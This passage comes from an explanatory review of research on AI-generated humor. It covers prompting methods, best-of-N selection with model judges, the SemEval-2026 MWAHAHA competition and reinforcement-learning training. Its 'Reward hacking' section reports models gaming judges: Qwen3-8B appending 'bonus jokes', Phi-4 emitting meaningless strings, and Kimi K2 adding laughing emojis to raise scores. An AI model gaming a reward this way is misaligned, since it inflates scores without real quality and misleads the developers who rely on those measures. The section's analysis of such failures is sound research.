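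Models that reason before they answer had less to gain from better prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 49.2 for variety with the plain request, well above the three non-reasoning models in the table, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 56.2. So repetition may be less of a problem in newer models, many of which reason by default.

The quality scores hardly changed, and Llama's fell. This could mean that the new jokes were about as good as the old ones, or that the model judging them can't distinguish better jokes from worse ones. Sakabe and colleagues found that other model judges gave nearly the same scores to popular and unpopular oogiri answers. The people in Zhang and colleagues' study rated only how much the jokes differed, so the study can't show whether anyone found the new jokes funnier.

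It doesn't show that the jokes were new, either. When asked for jokes about drinking, the model first gave five variations on the joke that atoms make up everything. With Verbalized Sampling, it gave one about a ghost who can't get a drink because the bar doesn't "serve spirits", and another about someone on a whiskey diet who has "lost three days already". Both are old jokes, so in this example the better prompt increased variety without producing new jokes.

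Variety still matters when testing what a model can do, because thirty requests that return the same joke amount to one attempt. Suppose 2% of the different jokes a model could tell are good. If thirty requests produce only two different jokes, the chance that at least one is good is about 4%, compared with about 40% if they produce 25, although someone still has to recognize the good one.

### Associations first, jokes second

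Another approach is to have the model do some of the work before it writes the joke. Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy (2024), in *Humor Mechanics*, first had GPT-4 analyze 30 one-liners that people had ranked highly and turn the analyses into a list of general rules for jokes. GPT-4 then wrote new jokes in several steps, each with its own prompt. When the subject was "chip", the steps went like this:

1. GPT-4 listed 20 short associations, among them a potato snack, a silicon wafer, a poker token, a golf shot, party food with dip, and the chip on a resentful person's shoulder.
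2. It expanded each association into a longer description. The one about the shoulder became a description of someone who is easily angered or offended.
3. It merged related items and dropped weak ones, which left six. The snack and the party food became one item, and the shoulder joined "chip off the old block" under common phrases.
4. It wrote jokes using this list and the general rules.

In one of the results, the speaker puts a chip on their shoulder, but nobody takes offense and "they just asked if I had any dip". This is a joke in Raskin's sense because "chip" can refer to a grudge or a snack, and the request for dip makes the reader switch from the first meaning to the second. Both meanings were on the list before GPT-4 began to write, so it only had to find a sentence that fit both.

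Other results were worse. One joke called eating a clock made of chips "time-consuming". The joke about eating a clock is old, and the chips add nothing to it. The associations gave GPT-4 new material, but it could still use it in a familiar form of joke.

Five native English speakers rated each joke without being told how it had been produced. They scored it from 1 to 5 for funniness and noted whether they had heard it before. They also rated popular jokes from Reddit for comparison.

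| | Funniness | Already known |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given only the subject | 2.56 | 27% |
| With the general rules | 2.66 | 24% |
| With rules and short associations | 2.67 | 19% |
| With rules and expanded associations | 2.55 | 20% |
| With rules and refined associations (full method) | 2.72 | 18% |
| Jokes from Reddit | 2.38 | 27% |

The full method reduced the share of jokes that people already knew, and the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000008). The gain in funniness is much less certain. With each joke's ratings averaged into one score, the difference between the full method and the plain request had a p-value of 0.069. It fell to 0.029 when Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy counted every rating separately, but the five ratings of each joke are not independent, so 0.069 is the better figure.

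The steps also didn't help consistently. Expanding the associations lowered the average score from 2.67 to 2.55, a drop nearly as large as the full method's total gain of 0.16. Either this step made the jokes worse and the next one made up for it, or differences of this size are mostly noise. Very few of the full method's jokes scored 4 or 5, so it did little to produce the excellent jokes a skeptic would want to see.

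Even the plain request led to far less repetition here than in 2023. Raters recognized 27% of the jokes, whereas about 90% of ChatGPT's jokes in 2023 came from the same 25. The models and measures differ, and people forget some jokes they have heard, but part of the improvement probably came from the subjects. Tikhonov and Shtykovskiy chose them at random from common English words, most of which have no famous joke about them. Choosing a random subject may reduce repetition as much as all the steps that follow.

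### From coffee to a cow

A cartoon gives the model a subject, but the model still has to find what is odd about it. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents HOMER, a system based on the General Theory of Verbal Humor that divides this work among three roles, all played by language models. The paper demonstrates HOMER on the New Yorker cartoon with the giant coffee mugs.

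The first role describes the scene, an office meeting, and looks for clashing scripts, in this case ordinary cups and absurdly large ones. The second role picks the cups as its target and builds a chain of associations from cups to coffee to milk to a cow. It adds words from a collection of existing jokes and keeps those that score well for relevance, ambiguity, and frequency in similar jokes. The third role uses all of this to write the caption, "HR says we can expense a cow now".

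The relevance score is meant to reward words that are both related to the target and in conflict with it. If S is the similarity of two words and O their opposition, both between 0 and 1, the score is

S + S × e^(−S) × O.

Opposition adds little to the score in this formula. A perfectly similar word with no opposition scores 1, while a half-similar word with maximum opposition scores only 0.80. "Opposition" here also means only that the two words share few neighbors in a dictionary of word relations, which is much looser than what Raskin meant. The clash in the caption comes mainly from the first role, which picked out the size of the cups.

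Shang and colleagues compared HOMER with other methods, including Creative Leap-of-Thought (CLoT), a 2024 system that reasons in several steps and improves using its own results. For the coffee cartoon, CLoT and GPT-4o both wrote captions about caffeine at work that left out the size of the cups. On two collections of New Yorker cartoons, HOMER did about 7% better on average than the other methods, based on automatic measures and human judges.

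The cow is a poor example of imagination, however, because the speaker in the published caption also asks for a cow, and researchers have used that caption as an example since at least 2022. A model that had read the caption could easily connect coffee to a cow without the theory. A cartoon drawn after the model's training, with no published captions, would be a better demonstration.

### Looking harder at the picture

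*HumorSkills* (Kim and Chilton, 2026) uses a similar approach to write the kind of captions that young people put under Instagram pictures. GPT-4o first describes the image in detail and suggests what might be funny about it. It then invents ten everyday conflicts, for example at work or in a relationship, that resemble the scene. A second model writes 15 captions about the image and 15 about the conflicts, and a third picks the best five.

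One picture shows a huge excavator tearing down a building while a person sprays the rubble with a hose. The conflict step turned this into the end of a relationship, and the caption became "me mopping up my last relationship". With a plain prompt, GPT-4o more often punned on the most obvious object, as in "running on fumes, literally" for a picture of a runner smoking a cigarette.

In a survey, 32 people rated captions for funniness on a 5-point scale without being told that AI had written any of them. The system's captions averaged 2.27, GPT-4o's averaged 2.06, and the five most popular human captions for each picture averaged 2.35. The system also beat GPT-4o by 0.29 points on ordinary photographs and by 0.18 on museum art.

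These are the clearest gains in funniness from any of the multi-step methods, but better prompts don't fully explain them. The model that wrote the captions had received extra training on 80 popular Instagram captions, and the system submitted the best five of 30, while GPT-4o's five were not chosen from a larger set. Kim and Chilton acknowledge that a more careful prompt might have closed some of the gap. Running the system without the extra training and picking five of its 30 captions at random would show how much the observation and the conflicts contribute.

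The human captions had also been selected, by thousands of Instagram users, and the system came within 0.08 points of them. That is impressive, although even the human captions scored below 3, which meant "somewhat funny". Kim and Chilton found that the system's captions were funnier but did not measure whether they were original, which is the opposite of the gap in the evidence for Verbalized Sampling.

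### What the prompts have not tried

Much of the repetition seems to come from how jokes are requested. Assistants that tell the same joke over and over will tell five different ones if asked for five, so post-training made the other jokes harder to elicit but didn't erase them. There is less evidence that better prompts make jokes funnier. The only blind ratings of jokes that differed only in the prompt were collected for *Humor Mechanics*, and they show a gain of 0.16 points, which could be chance. The models of 2023 and 2024 may therefore simply not have been very good at jokes.

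But every prompt described here still asked for a joke or a funny caption, so none tested whether models are funnier when a conversation gives them something to react to. To test this, a researcher could have the same model write jokes on a list of subjects and replies in comment threads about those subjects. Raters would then judge the best lines from both, with enough of each thread to follow the reply. For a fair comparison, each joke would need an equally long introduction, because some of a reply's charm may come from the comments people wrote before it.

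## Writing many jokes and choosing the best

Better prompts made models' jokes more varied, but there is little evidence that they made the typical joke funnier. If a model writes a good joke only now and then, another approach is best-of-N, in which the model writes N jokes and a judge, either a person or another model, picks the one it prefers. This can work even when the average joke is poor, provided the judge can recognize the good ones. But when good jokes are rare, even a fairly accurate judge will mostly pick bad ones.

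### How many drafts it takes

Suppose each draft is good with probability p, independently of the others. A draft is bad with probability 1 − p, so all N drafts are bad with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one is good is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each draft has a 1% chance of being a good joke, a batch of 50 contains at least one good joke about 40% of the time, and a batch of 300 does about 95% of the time. A 95% chance of at least one good joke takes about 3/p drafts, where p is the chance that a single draft is good, so a model that writes one good joke in a thousand needs about 3,000 drafts.

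Real drafts are not independent. Repeats add nothing, so only different jokes count towards N. The value of p also varies by subject. Suppose the model writes a good joke 2% of the time on half of subjects and never on the other half. The average is still 1%, but 300 drafts now produce a good joke for only about half of subjects, and further drafts hardly help.

### A judge who makes mistakes

Someone still has to find the good joke. Let s be the rate at which the judge passes good jokes and f the rate at which it passes bad ones. Take 1,000 drafts with p = 1%, s = 80% and f = 10%. The judge passes 8 of the 10 good jokes and 99 of the 990 bad ones, so only 8 of the 107 jokes it passes are good, or about 7%. The general formula for this share is

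ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This judge is right about 90% of all drafts, yet most of what it approves is bad, because bad jokes far outnumber good ones. If f falls to 1%, the judge passes 8 good jokes and about 10 bad ones, and the share of approved jokes that are good rises to about 45%. If the judge instead recognized every good joke (s = 100%) but f stayed at 10%, the share would be only 9%.

The formula is easier to read as odds. Among the jokes that pass, the ratio of good to bad is

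p / (1 − p) × s / f.

Doubling the rate of good jokes has the same effect as halving the rate at which bad ones pass. The number of drafts doesn't change the odds that a passing joke is good, because extra drafts add good and bad jokes in the same proportion. If a program picks at random among the jokes that pass, its choice is good about 7% of the time whether it started with 50 drafts or 300. With 300 drafts, the judge is the bottleneck, because the drafts include a good joke 95% of the time, but in most of those cases the program picks a bad one.

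A second judge can help. If two judges with f = 10% make mistakes independently and a joke has to pass both, about 6 good jokes and 10 bad ones get through, and the share of good ones rises to 39%. If both judges accept the same bad jokes, the second adds nothing. Two language models with similar training may well share many of their mistakes.

Many judges score or rank the drafts instead of passing or failing them. More drafts then do help, but slowly. If quality and scores both follow a bell curve and correlate at c, the expected quality of the top-scoring draft is

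c × m_N

standard deviations above the average draft. Here m_N is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 0.56 for 2 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 2.88 for 300. In Sakabe and colleagues' study of oogiri, models' ratings correlated with people's at only 0.17 to 0.27. With c = 0.25, the pick from 50 drafts would be 0.56 standard deviations above average. A perfect judge would do as well by choosing the better of two.

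### How editors do it

Professional comedy also relies on producing far more material than is used. In 2008, This American Life's *Tough Room* followed two days of headline meetings at *The Onion*, where the staff went through about 600 headlines to fill 16 places in an issue, or 2.7%. Emma Allen, *The New Yorker*'s cartoon editor, told Nyce in *Secrets of The New Yorker's Cartoon Department* (2026) that she looks at about 1,000 rough drawings a week and shows about 60 to the editor-in-chief, David Remnick, and that the magazine buys about 15.

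Stanford Magazine's *The Gag Economy* gives a slightly lower rate, reporting that *The New Yorker* buys 10 to 20 drawings from as many as 1,500 by regular contributors and hundreds more by strangers. The rate was similar in 2013, when Poynter reported that the magazine accepted 16 or 17 of 1,000. Bob Mankoff, the cartoon editor who gave that figure, had received 2,000 rejections before he sold the magazine his first cartoon.

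These rates are not estimates of p, because the number of places is fixed. *The Onion* would still have printed 16 headlines if 300 of the 600 had been excellent. The writers had also presumably dropped their worst ideas before the meeting, so the share of good jokes among all their ideas could be lower than the acceptance rate suggests.

At *The Onion*, eight people attended the first meeting, and a headline passed if two of the writer's colleagues voted for it. If each of the seven listeners independently voted for 80% of good headlines and 10% of bad ones, a good headline would almost always get two votes, and a bad one would get them 15% of the time. This rule lets through more bad jokes than a single listener would, but it loses almost no good ones. The staff could then discuss the remaining headlines at length.

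In those later discussions, the staff applied a different standard. Most of the headlines that got the biggest laughs on Monday never reached the paper. One writer, Megan Ganz, recalled that everybody had laughed at a headline about a woman sobbing near a penguin exhibit, until they tried to work out what the article would say. The staff also rejected jokes they considered tired. Because the editors wanted more than a first laugh, a program that predicted those laughs perfectly would still have chosen different headlines than they did.

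The writers were also poor judges of their own work. Todd Hanson, who had been there longest, read out a headline about a man's sideburns and immediately said it wasn't funny, but a colleague rather liked it. A model that picks its favorite from its own drafts may have the same problem.

### A competition for joke-writing programs

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested many such methods on the same items in a competition called MWAHAHA, short for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". It was Task 1 of the 2026 edition of SemEval, an annual series of competitions for language software. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first such competition for general-purpose humor generation. It had 309 registered users, and 37 teams entered the final evaluation.

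SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) announced a contest with two parts. In the main part, programs wrote jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese. To make copying from the web hard, the organizers required each joke either to relate to a given news headline or to contain two words that rarely occur together. In the other part, programs wrote captions of up to 20 words for short animated images. The organizers supplied no rated jokes, so teams could not learn the voters' taste from official data.

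The final test had 300 items in each language. Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues (2026) report in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* that 275 of these had only a headline, 24 had a headline and two words, and one had only two words. The results therefore mostly concern topical jokes. Ajayi and Mitra used the same 300 English items for HumorRank, where models did the judging.

In MWAHAHA, people did. Voters saw two jokes written for the same item and chose the funnier one. According to MWAHAHA's *Results*, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organizers also paid participants whom they recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research subjects. They turned the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings on a scale like the one chess uses. On the usual version of that scale, a system rated d points above another should win a share of comparisons equal to

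1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 40 points means winning about 56% of the time. The organizers calculated 95% confidence intervals by recomputing the ratings many times from random resamples of the votes. A system's rank depended on how many others were significantly better, so several systems could share first place.

### Where the baseline finished

The organizers entered a baseline that gave simple prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model from 2025. The baseline tied for first place in every part of the competition. The table compares its ratings for written jokes with those of two systems that generate many drafts and choose among them.

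| | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| RAGthoven | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| lmfaoooo | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |
| Highest rating of any system | 1081 | 1182 | 1120 |
| Systems ranked | 33 | 16 | 21 |
| Systems sharing first place | 9 | 2 | 8 |

In English, no system had a higher rating than the baseline. Castro and colleagues write that most of the elaborate systems "only marginally surpassed" it, but this overstates the results for the written jokes, where only six entries across the three languages had a higher rating.

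The shared ranks caused some confusion. In a post on the competition's forum, *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking*, Barzel (2026) asked whether one team had come third or fourth. Santiago Castro, one of the organizers, replied that it was first, "along with 8 other systems (including the baseline)".

Two systems that share a rank aren't necessarily equally funny. In English, the baseline's rating of 1081 is above lmfaoooo's whole interval, which runs from 1009 to 1064. The difference between two systems can also be statistically significant even when their intervals overlap. If the baseline's interval was as wide as lmfaoooo's and the errors in the two ratings were independent, a gap of about 39 points would have been significant. The actual gap was 40, so the baseline may well have been slightly better.

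Voters could apparently tell systems apart when the difference was large. In the organizers' report on the December trial round, *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025), one English entry had a rating of 1282 and the baseline 1096. That gap implies that the entry would win about 74% of comparisons with the baseline. But the organizers counted only each participant's highest-rated submission, and the highest of several uncertain ratings tends to be too high, so the entry's true lead may have been smaller.

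### Twelve drafts and a model judge

Šuppa and colleagues built RAGthoven as a chain of prompts. The first produces a plan for a joke, which names two opposed scripts, the norm that the joke violates, and the reason the violation is harmless. To help with the plan, the program retrieves four jokes on a related topic from a collection of 98. The second prompt produces 12 candidates, and the third produces criticism of them and one or two revised versions. In the last step, a model judge picks the winner based on surprise, harmlessness, concreteness, a strong ending, and adherence to the rules.

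The team compared versions of the program by reading their output, and thought the two largest improvements came from increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 12 and from adding the retrieved jokes. For a headline about Ryanair cutting a million seats in Spain, the version with four candidates joked that the airline had invented "Standing Class". The version with 12 said that more passengers would fit because "now the passengers are the seats". The second joke is stranger and arguably better, but one example can't show that this was typical, and nobody outside the team rated the versions.

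More elaborate versions let a model choose when to plan, write and judge, with up to 36 rounds of steps per joke. The team found no consistent improvement on 12 English items. One of these versions responded to the Ryanair headline by advising readers to "think spreadsheets, not scissors", which explains the news without making much of a joke about it.

The team also had to choose a model to write its final entries. For a headline about the European Union's failed attempt to regulate AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote that killer robots now had to accept all cookies before firing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that an algorithm must have ghostwritten the rules as a joke. Šuppa and colleagues chose Claude because they preferred its punchlines on a sample of items. Many readers would probably prefer Gemini's joke here, and a team's taste, like a model's, can differ from the voters'.

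### How lmfaoooo chooses a joke

The system called lmfaoooo has a more ambitious judge, which learns from people's choices. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that current models can already write many plausible jokes, and that the harder part is finding the one a particular audience will like best. Their system works in these steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 write 50 candidates for each item. They list and refine associations first, as in *Humor Mechanics*, and a further prompt asks for less probable answers.
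2. A program discards candidates that break the length limit or leave out a required word.
3. It groups candidates that are nearly the same and keeps the most typical one from each group.
4. A language model compares the remaining candidates in pairs on 17 features of humor.
5. A statistical model trained on people's choices uses those comparisons to predict which joke in each pair the audience would prefer.
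6. Bradley-Terry ratings combine the predictions into a ranking, and the system submits the joke at the top.

Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs. The system can save money by comparing only a few hundred well-chosen pairs, which can be enough for a ranking.

Tikhonov and Ivanov derived the features from pairs of jokes that people had compared. They had a language model write 7 to 10 short descriptions of how the jokes in each pair differed, several thousand in all. They then grouped similar descriptions, dropped the small groups and merged duplicates until 17 features were left. These include a clear punchline, economy of words, avoiding clichés, exaggeration, self-deprecation and dark humor.

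For example, the model used these features to compare two jokes about pi. In joke A, someone knows all the digits but always forgets the order. In joke B, the speaker tells a friend who is afraid of pi that it's irrational. For each feature, the model gave a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that joke A fits the feature better and 0 means that joke B does. Joke A did better on natural dialogue (1.0) and fresh perspective (0.95), and joke B did better on wordplay (0.0) and economy of words (0.05).

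The statistical model then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. An audience that loves puns should produce a large weight for wordplay, which would favor joke B. Training first removes features that add little to the prediction, then fits weights for the rest. A researcher can see from the weights what the judge rewards, which is rarely possible with a language model that only picks a winner.

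### How well the judge predicts people

Most of the system's data on people's taste came from Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare one-liners by different language models. Tikhonov and Ivanov published 2,543 comparisons from 391 sessions. A visitor could pick one joke as better, or call both good or both bad. The researchers used only the comparisons with a winner for training.

They also used votes on jokes from Reddit and the ratings that paid workers had given for *Humor Mechanics*. For each source, they fitted the judge on nine-tenths of the pairs and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. The table shows how often each method picked the joke that people preferred.

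| | 17 features, jokes compared in pairs | 17 features, each joke scored alone | Plain model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor Arena | 77% | 45% | 37% |
| Reddit | 83% | 63% | 41% |
| *Humor Mechanics* | 64% | 58% | 32% |

The plain judge was a language model that saw both jokes and picked the better one, without the features or any information about the audience. The full method therefore beat it partly because it had more information. A fairer comparison would give the plain judge some of the audience's past choices as examples.

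The 77% is surprisingly high. If one person's verdicts have a reliability of r, a judge that knew every joke's general appeal exactly would predict individual choices with an accuracy of at most

1/2 + arcsin(√r) / π,

assuming bell curves and an angle in radians. With r = 0.2, about the level of agreement in Hossain's headline data, the limit is 65%. An accuracy of 77% requires r to be at least 0.56.

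Visitors to Humor Arena may really have agreed that well. The one-liners came from models of differing ability, so some pairs probably had an obvious winner, and discarding the "both good" and "both bad" answers removed many close comparisons. A few visitors could also have cast a large share of the votes, in which case the judge may have learned their taste. Testing the judge on visitors whose votes were not in the training data would show how much this matters.

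### From one audience to another

The judge was much less accurate when it learned from one audience and predicted another's choices. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on Humor Arena | Tested on Reddit | Tested on *Humor Mechanics* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humor Arena | 77% | 61% | 61% |
| Reddit | 51% | 83% | 52% |
| *Humor Mechanics* | 66% | 72% | 64% |

The judge trained on Reddit was the most accurate on its own source and almost useless on the others. It may have learned something specific to Reddit, where votes also depend on when people post a joke and how many others see it. The judge trained on *Humor Mechanics* did better on Reddit than on its own source, so the paid workers' preferences were probably harder to predict from any data. Some preferences do seem to be shared, since Tikhonov and Ivanov report that a clear punchline and a subverted expectation mattered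 in every source.

This mattered for the competition because the voters were a new audience. Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to learn the voters' taste from the trial round, but the competition's format did not allow it. They therefore used the preferences from Humor Arena as the best substitute they had, including for the Spanish and Chinese jokes. The system shared first place in English and Chinese and came second in Spanish, with a rating of 1091 (interval 1053 to 1121). The Chinese interval, 1031 to 1127, contains the ratings of both the baseline and the highest-rated system.

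### Worse than guessing

The plain judge was right only 32% to 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. It could have had the opposite taste from people. If so, reversing its verdicts would raise its accuracy to 63% on Humor Arena, 59% on Reddit and 68% on *Humor Mechanics*. The last figure is higher than the trained judge's 64%, so reversing the plain judge's verdicts, without using the features, would have beaten the full system on that source.

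That is hard to believe, because the plain judge would have to be consistently wrong about three different audiences. A model can disagree with one audience, as GPT-5.1 did with oogiri fans overall, but other model judges have agreed with people at least weakly, including Llama in Ajayi and Mitra's test with three students.

A simpler explanation is that some answers named no winner and counted as wrong. If the judge gives no usable verdict on a share t of the pairs and is right about a share a of the others, its measured accuracy is

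(1 − t) × a.

A judge that failed to choose in 38% of pairs and was right in 60% of the rest would score 37%. Such a high rate of ties is quite possible, since one of Ajayi and Mitra's early prompts produced ties in about 62% of comparisons. With that many ties, even a judge that was right every time it chose would score only about 38%.

The order of the jokes could have a similar effect. If researchers show each pair in both orders and count the judge as right only when it picks the correct joke both times, a judge that guesses at random will score 25%. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't report how they treated ties, refusals or the order of the jokes, so we can't tell from their figures which explanation is right.

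Their own results give some further reason to suspect the scoring. On Humor Arena, the method that scored each joke separately was right only 45% of the time, even though it was trained on the same audience's judgments. That training shouldn't make it favor jokes the audience dislikes. Either the training had no effect and accuracy fell below 50% by chance, or something in the procedure pushed it below 50%.

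The raw verdicts would show whether the plain judge really had the opposite taste. It did if it named a winner in nearly every pair, saw the jokes in random order and still chose the less popular one 63% of the time. Without those verdicts, its 37% is poor evidence that language models prefer less popular jokes, and the 40-point gap between it and the trained judge probably overstates the real difference.

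### Why choosing added so little

Several other teams generated many drafts and chose among them. Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, produced up to 50 candidates in 15 styles based on comedians. A smaller model rated them, and people helped make the final choice. The smaller model was trained on ratings from the model that wrote the jokes, so it probably favored the same kinds of jokes. The system ranked second in Chinese. Bazzo, Faé and colleagues (2026) used different families of models to write candidates, then selected among them in a separate stage. Their system was one of nine that tied for first place in English.

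None of these systems clearly beat the simple baseline in its language, but best-of-N with a weak judge could produce a real improvement that would be hard to see in the votes. Suppose general appeal accounts for 20% of the variation in people's verdicts, and a judge whose scores correlate with that appeal at 0.25 picks the joke it scores highest out of 12. Its choice would beat a random joke from the same 12-joke process in about 55% of votes, a lead of about 36 rating points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in many of the ratings. The choice of a perfect judge of general appeal would win about 70% of votes, a lead of about 150 points, which the competition would easily have detected.

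The candidates may also have been too similar in quality for the judge to tell apart. Humor Arena compares one-liners from many models, whereas lmfaoooo had to rank jokes by three strong models about the same headline. A judge that can tell good jokes from terrible ones may not be able to rank jokes that are all fairly good.

The competition can't show how much each team gained by choosing among jokes, because the teams' models and prompts also differed from the baseline's. RAGthoven, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and instructed it not to mock people or groups, which may have ruled out some jokes that voters would have liked. Perhaps its judge helped but the rest of its process made the jokes worse.

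A team could measure the effect of its judge by entering two versions of the same system, one submitting the judge's choice and the other a random candidate from the same pool. If voters preferred the judge's choices, selection would have helped. If they showed no preference, the pool might still contain better jokes that the judge missed. To check, people could read all 50 candidates for a sample of headlines and pick their favorites. That is a lot of reading, but it should be manageable, since a cartoon editor gets through a thousand drawings in one sitting. A new group could then compare those favorites with the judge's choices.

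## Training a model to be funnier

Training uses the judge's choices to change the model so that it writes more of what the judge scored highly, whereas picking the best of many drafts leaves the model unchanged. Training is therefore the strongest form of elicitation, but it relies on the judge even more heavily than selection does.

### Bringing out an ability or adding one

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for some of its own outputs. In the ideal case, as in post-training, it multiplies each joke's relative probability by exp(r/β), where r is the joke's reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This only makes some jokes more common and others rarer.

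The change can still be large. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's jokes is excellent and scores 9, and the rest score 5. If β is 0.5, training multiplies the relative probability of the excellent jokes by e^8, or about 3,000, so they make up 23% of the model's output. In practice, though, training can reward only the jokes that the model writes during training. If it writes eight drafts per request, an excellent one will appear about once in 1,250 requests.

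Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate finished examples. Training on a few dozen jokes in a certain format probably brings out what the model could already do, while training on thousands of jokes by a larger model can add material it never had. Reinforcement learning can also build a new skill through many small steps. To find out whether training added an ability or brought out an existing one, a researcher can collect a very large number of jokes from the model as it was before the training. If good jokes of the new kind occasionally appear, training mostly made them more common.

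### Write, score, update

Most of the experiments below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a variant of it. Each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several jokes for the same request.
2. A judge scores them.
3. A program adjusts the model so that jokes with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

The size of the adjustment depends on each joke's "advantage":

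A = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four jokes score 5, 6, 6 and 9, the average is 6.5 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The best joke has an advantage of 1.67 and the worst has −1.

Model judges often give nearly everything the same score. If all four jokes score 7, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If three score 7 and one scores 8, the 8 has an advantage of 1.73, slightly more than the 9 had in the first group. Dividing by a small standard deviation turns a one-point difference into a strong signal, even if the judge gave the extra point for no good reason.

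### Jokes written for GPT-4.1

In an informal experiment in 2025, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote jokes and GPT-4.1 scored them, at first by rating how funny each joke was from 1 to 5. Qwen soon repeated only classic jokes, which is a reasonable way to score well because those jokes are known to make people laugh.

The experimenters then gave GPT-4.1 a longer rubric that also rewarded originality. Scores rose and the jokes became absurd. Qwen began adding a "bonus joke" after the punchline, and GPT-4.1 rewarded it. One joke with a tiny alien spaceship in its bonus got 6 out of 10 for humor and 7 for originality. The experimenters found the highest-scoring joke, which got a total of 20, much less funny than GPT-4.1 did.

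For the next attempt, GPT-4.1 gave a single score for humor and only took originality into account. Scores rose again, to a maximum of 9 out of 10. One of the two top jokes involved a timeshare in hell. GPT-4.1 seemed to overrate jokes about people the devil had cheated, so the experimenters went back to an earlier version of the model and trained it again. The new winner began with a cat and a laser pointer, then moved on to wizardry, portals to a "Realm of Snacks", mice forming a union, and an accidental LinkedIn message.

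Each of these turns is unexpected, but no second reading makes them fit together. The joke has plenty of incongruity and no resolution.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a judge's score without raising the quality that the score was meant to measure. Qwen could learn to do this without intending to cheat, because whenever a joke with a bonus ending scored above the rest of its group, the update made bonus endings a little more common.

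Best-of-N can reward the same flaws, but it can only pick from what the model ordinarily writes. Training changes the model, and each round builds on the last, so after hundreds of rounds the model can produce text that no ordinary batch would contain. One experiment showed this by reversing the reward, so that a model earned points for jokes the judge found *unfunny*. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning responded with a question about a coffee bean at a prom, followed by a long string of meaningless characters. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this response 10 out of 10 for unfunniness, even though it was no longer a joke.

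Readers of the Qwen experiment proposed several repairs to the judge:

- **Ask for honesty.** One reader told Claude 3.7 to expect many jokes, some good and some bad, and to be completely honest. Its score for the winning joke fell from 6 to 3 out of 10, and it now correctly criticized the joke as disjointed. When another reader tried something similar, Claude made the same criticism but still gave the joke 7.
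- **Give known jokes a zero.** The judge would then not need to reward originality, which had pushed Qwen towards absurdity.
- **Rank the jokes instead of scoring them.** This would prevent ties, though it wouldn't improve the judge's taste.
- **Average three different judges.** This helps only if the judges make different mistakes.
- **Require a structure.** Everything before the last sentence must be set-up, and the last sentence must contain one realization that pays it off.

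A reader who tried the last idea got a joke from o4-mini about someone who studies wheat proteins and yeast lineages, then realizes they have been looking for their family history in a sourdough starter. The joke has the required form, but its ending explains nothing. GPT-4o and Claude both rated it above the most popular joke on a Reddit forum for clean jokes, and Gemini rated it only slightly below. Averaging the three judges' scores would therefore have rewarded it too.

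A rule can block a trick that a model uses to raise its score, once somebody has noticed the trick. A developer who trained Kimi K2, a very large open model, had another model score its jokes on seven points, such as whether they named specific people and stuck to one premise. After a few hundred rounds of training, Kimi was ending every sentence with a laughing emoji. The developer added a rule that gave such jokes a zero, and later published 20 examples, a few of them quite witty. But before the scored training, Kimi had learned to imitate social media posts, including about 200,000 tweets collected for the project, and nobody reported checking whether the witty lines were already in those posts.

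### HumorGen's six personas

Ajayi and Mitra's *HumorGen* trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, mainly by having it imitate jokes from two larger models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B. The larger models wrote 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts from the MWAHAHA competition, using six comic personas: a neurotic, a cynic, an observer of everyday life, a wordsmith, an optimist and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 compared the jokes in pairs, and the smaller model learned to imitate the ten best for each prompt.

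Ajayi and Mitra then trained this model further in two ways. The first was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of jokes and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The second was a variant of GRPO that used the existing scores of all 24 jokes instead of having the model write new jokes. The table shows ratings from two model judges on 50 news headlines that were not used in training.

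| | Llama 3.3 as judge | Qwen 2.5 72B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1379 | 1285 |
| Kimi K2 | 1280 | 1211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1248 | 1144 |
| HumorGen, imitation only | 1140 | 1194 |
| HumorGen, then DPO | 1135 | 1203 |
| HumorGen, then GRPO variant | 1090 | 1129 |
| The 7B model before training | 673 | 713 |

With Llama as the judge, the imitation-trained model came fourth, behind three much larger systems. Its rating implies that it would beat its own starting model in about 94% of comparisons and Kimi K2, the better of its two teachers, in 31%. Because it learned from larger models' jokes, the gain comes at least partly from new teaching and is weak evidence of what the small model could already do.

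Both judges were connected to the model they judged. Llama had picked the model's training jokes. Qwen 2.5 72B did not help pick them, but it belongs to the same family as the trained model and one of that model's teachers.

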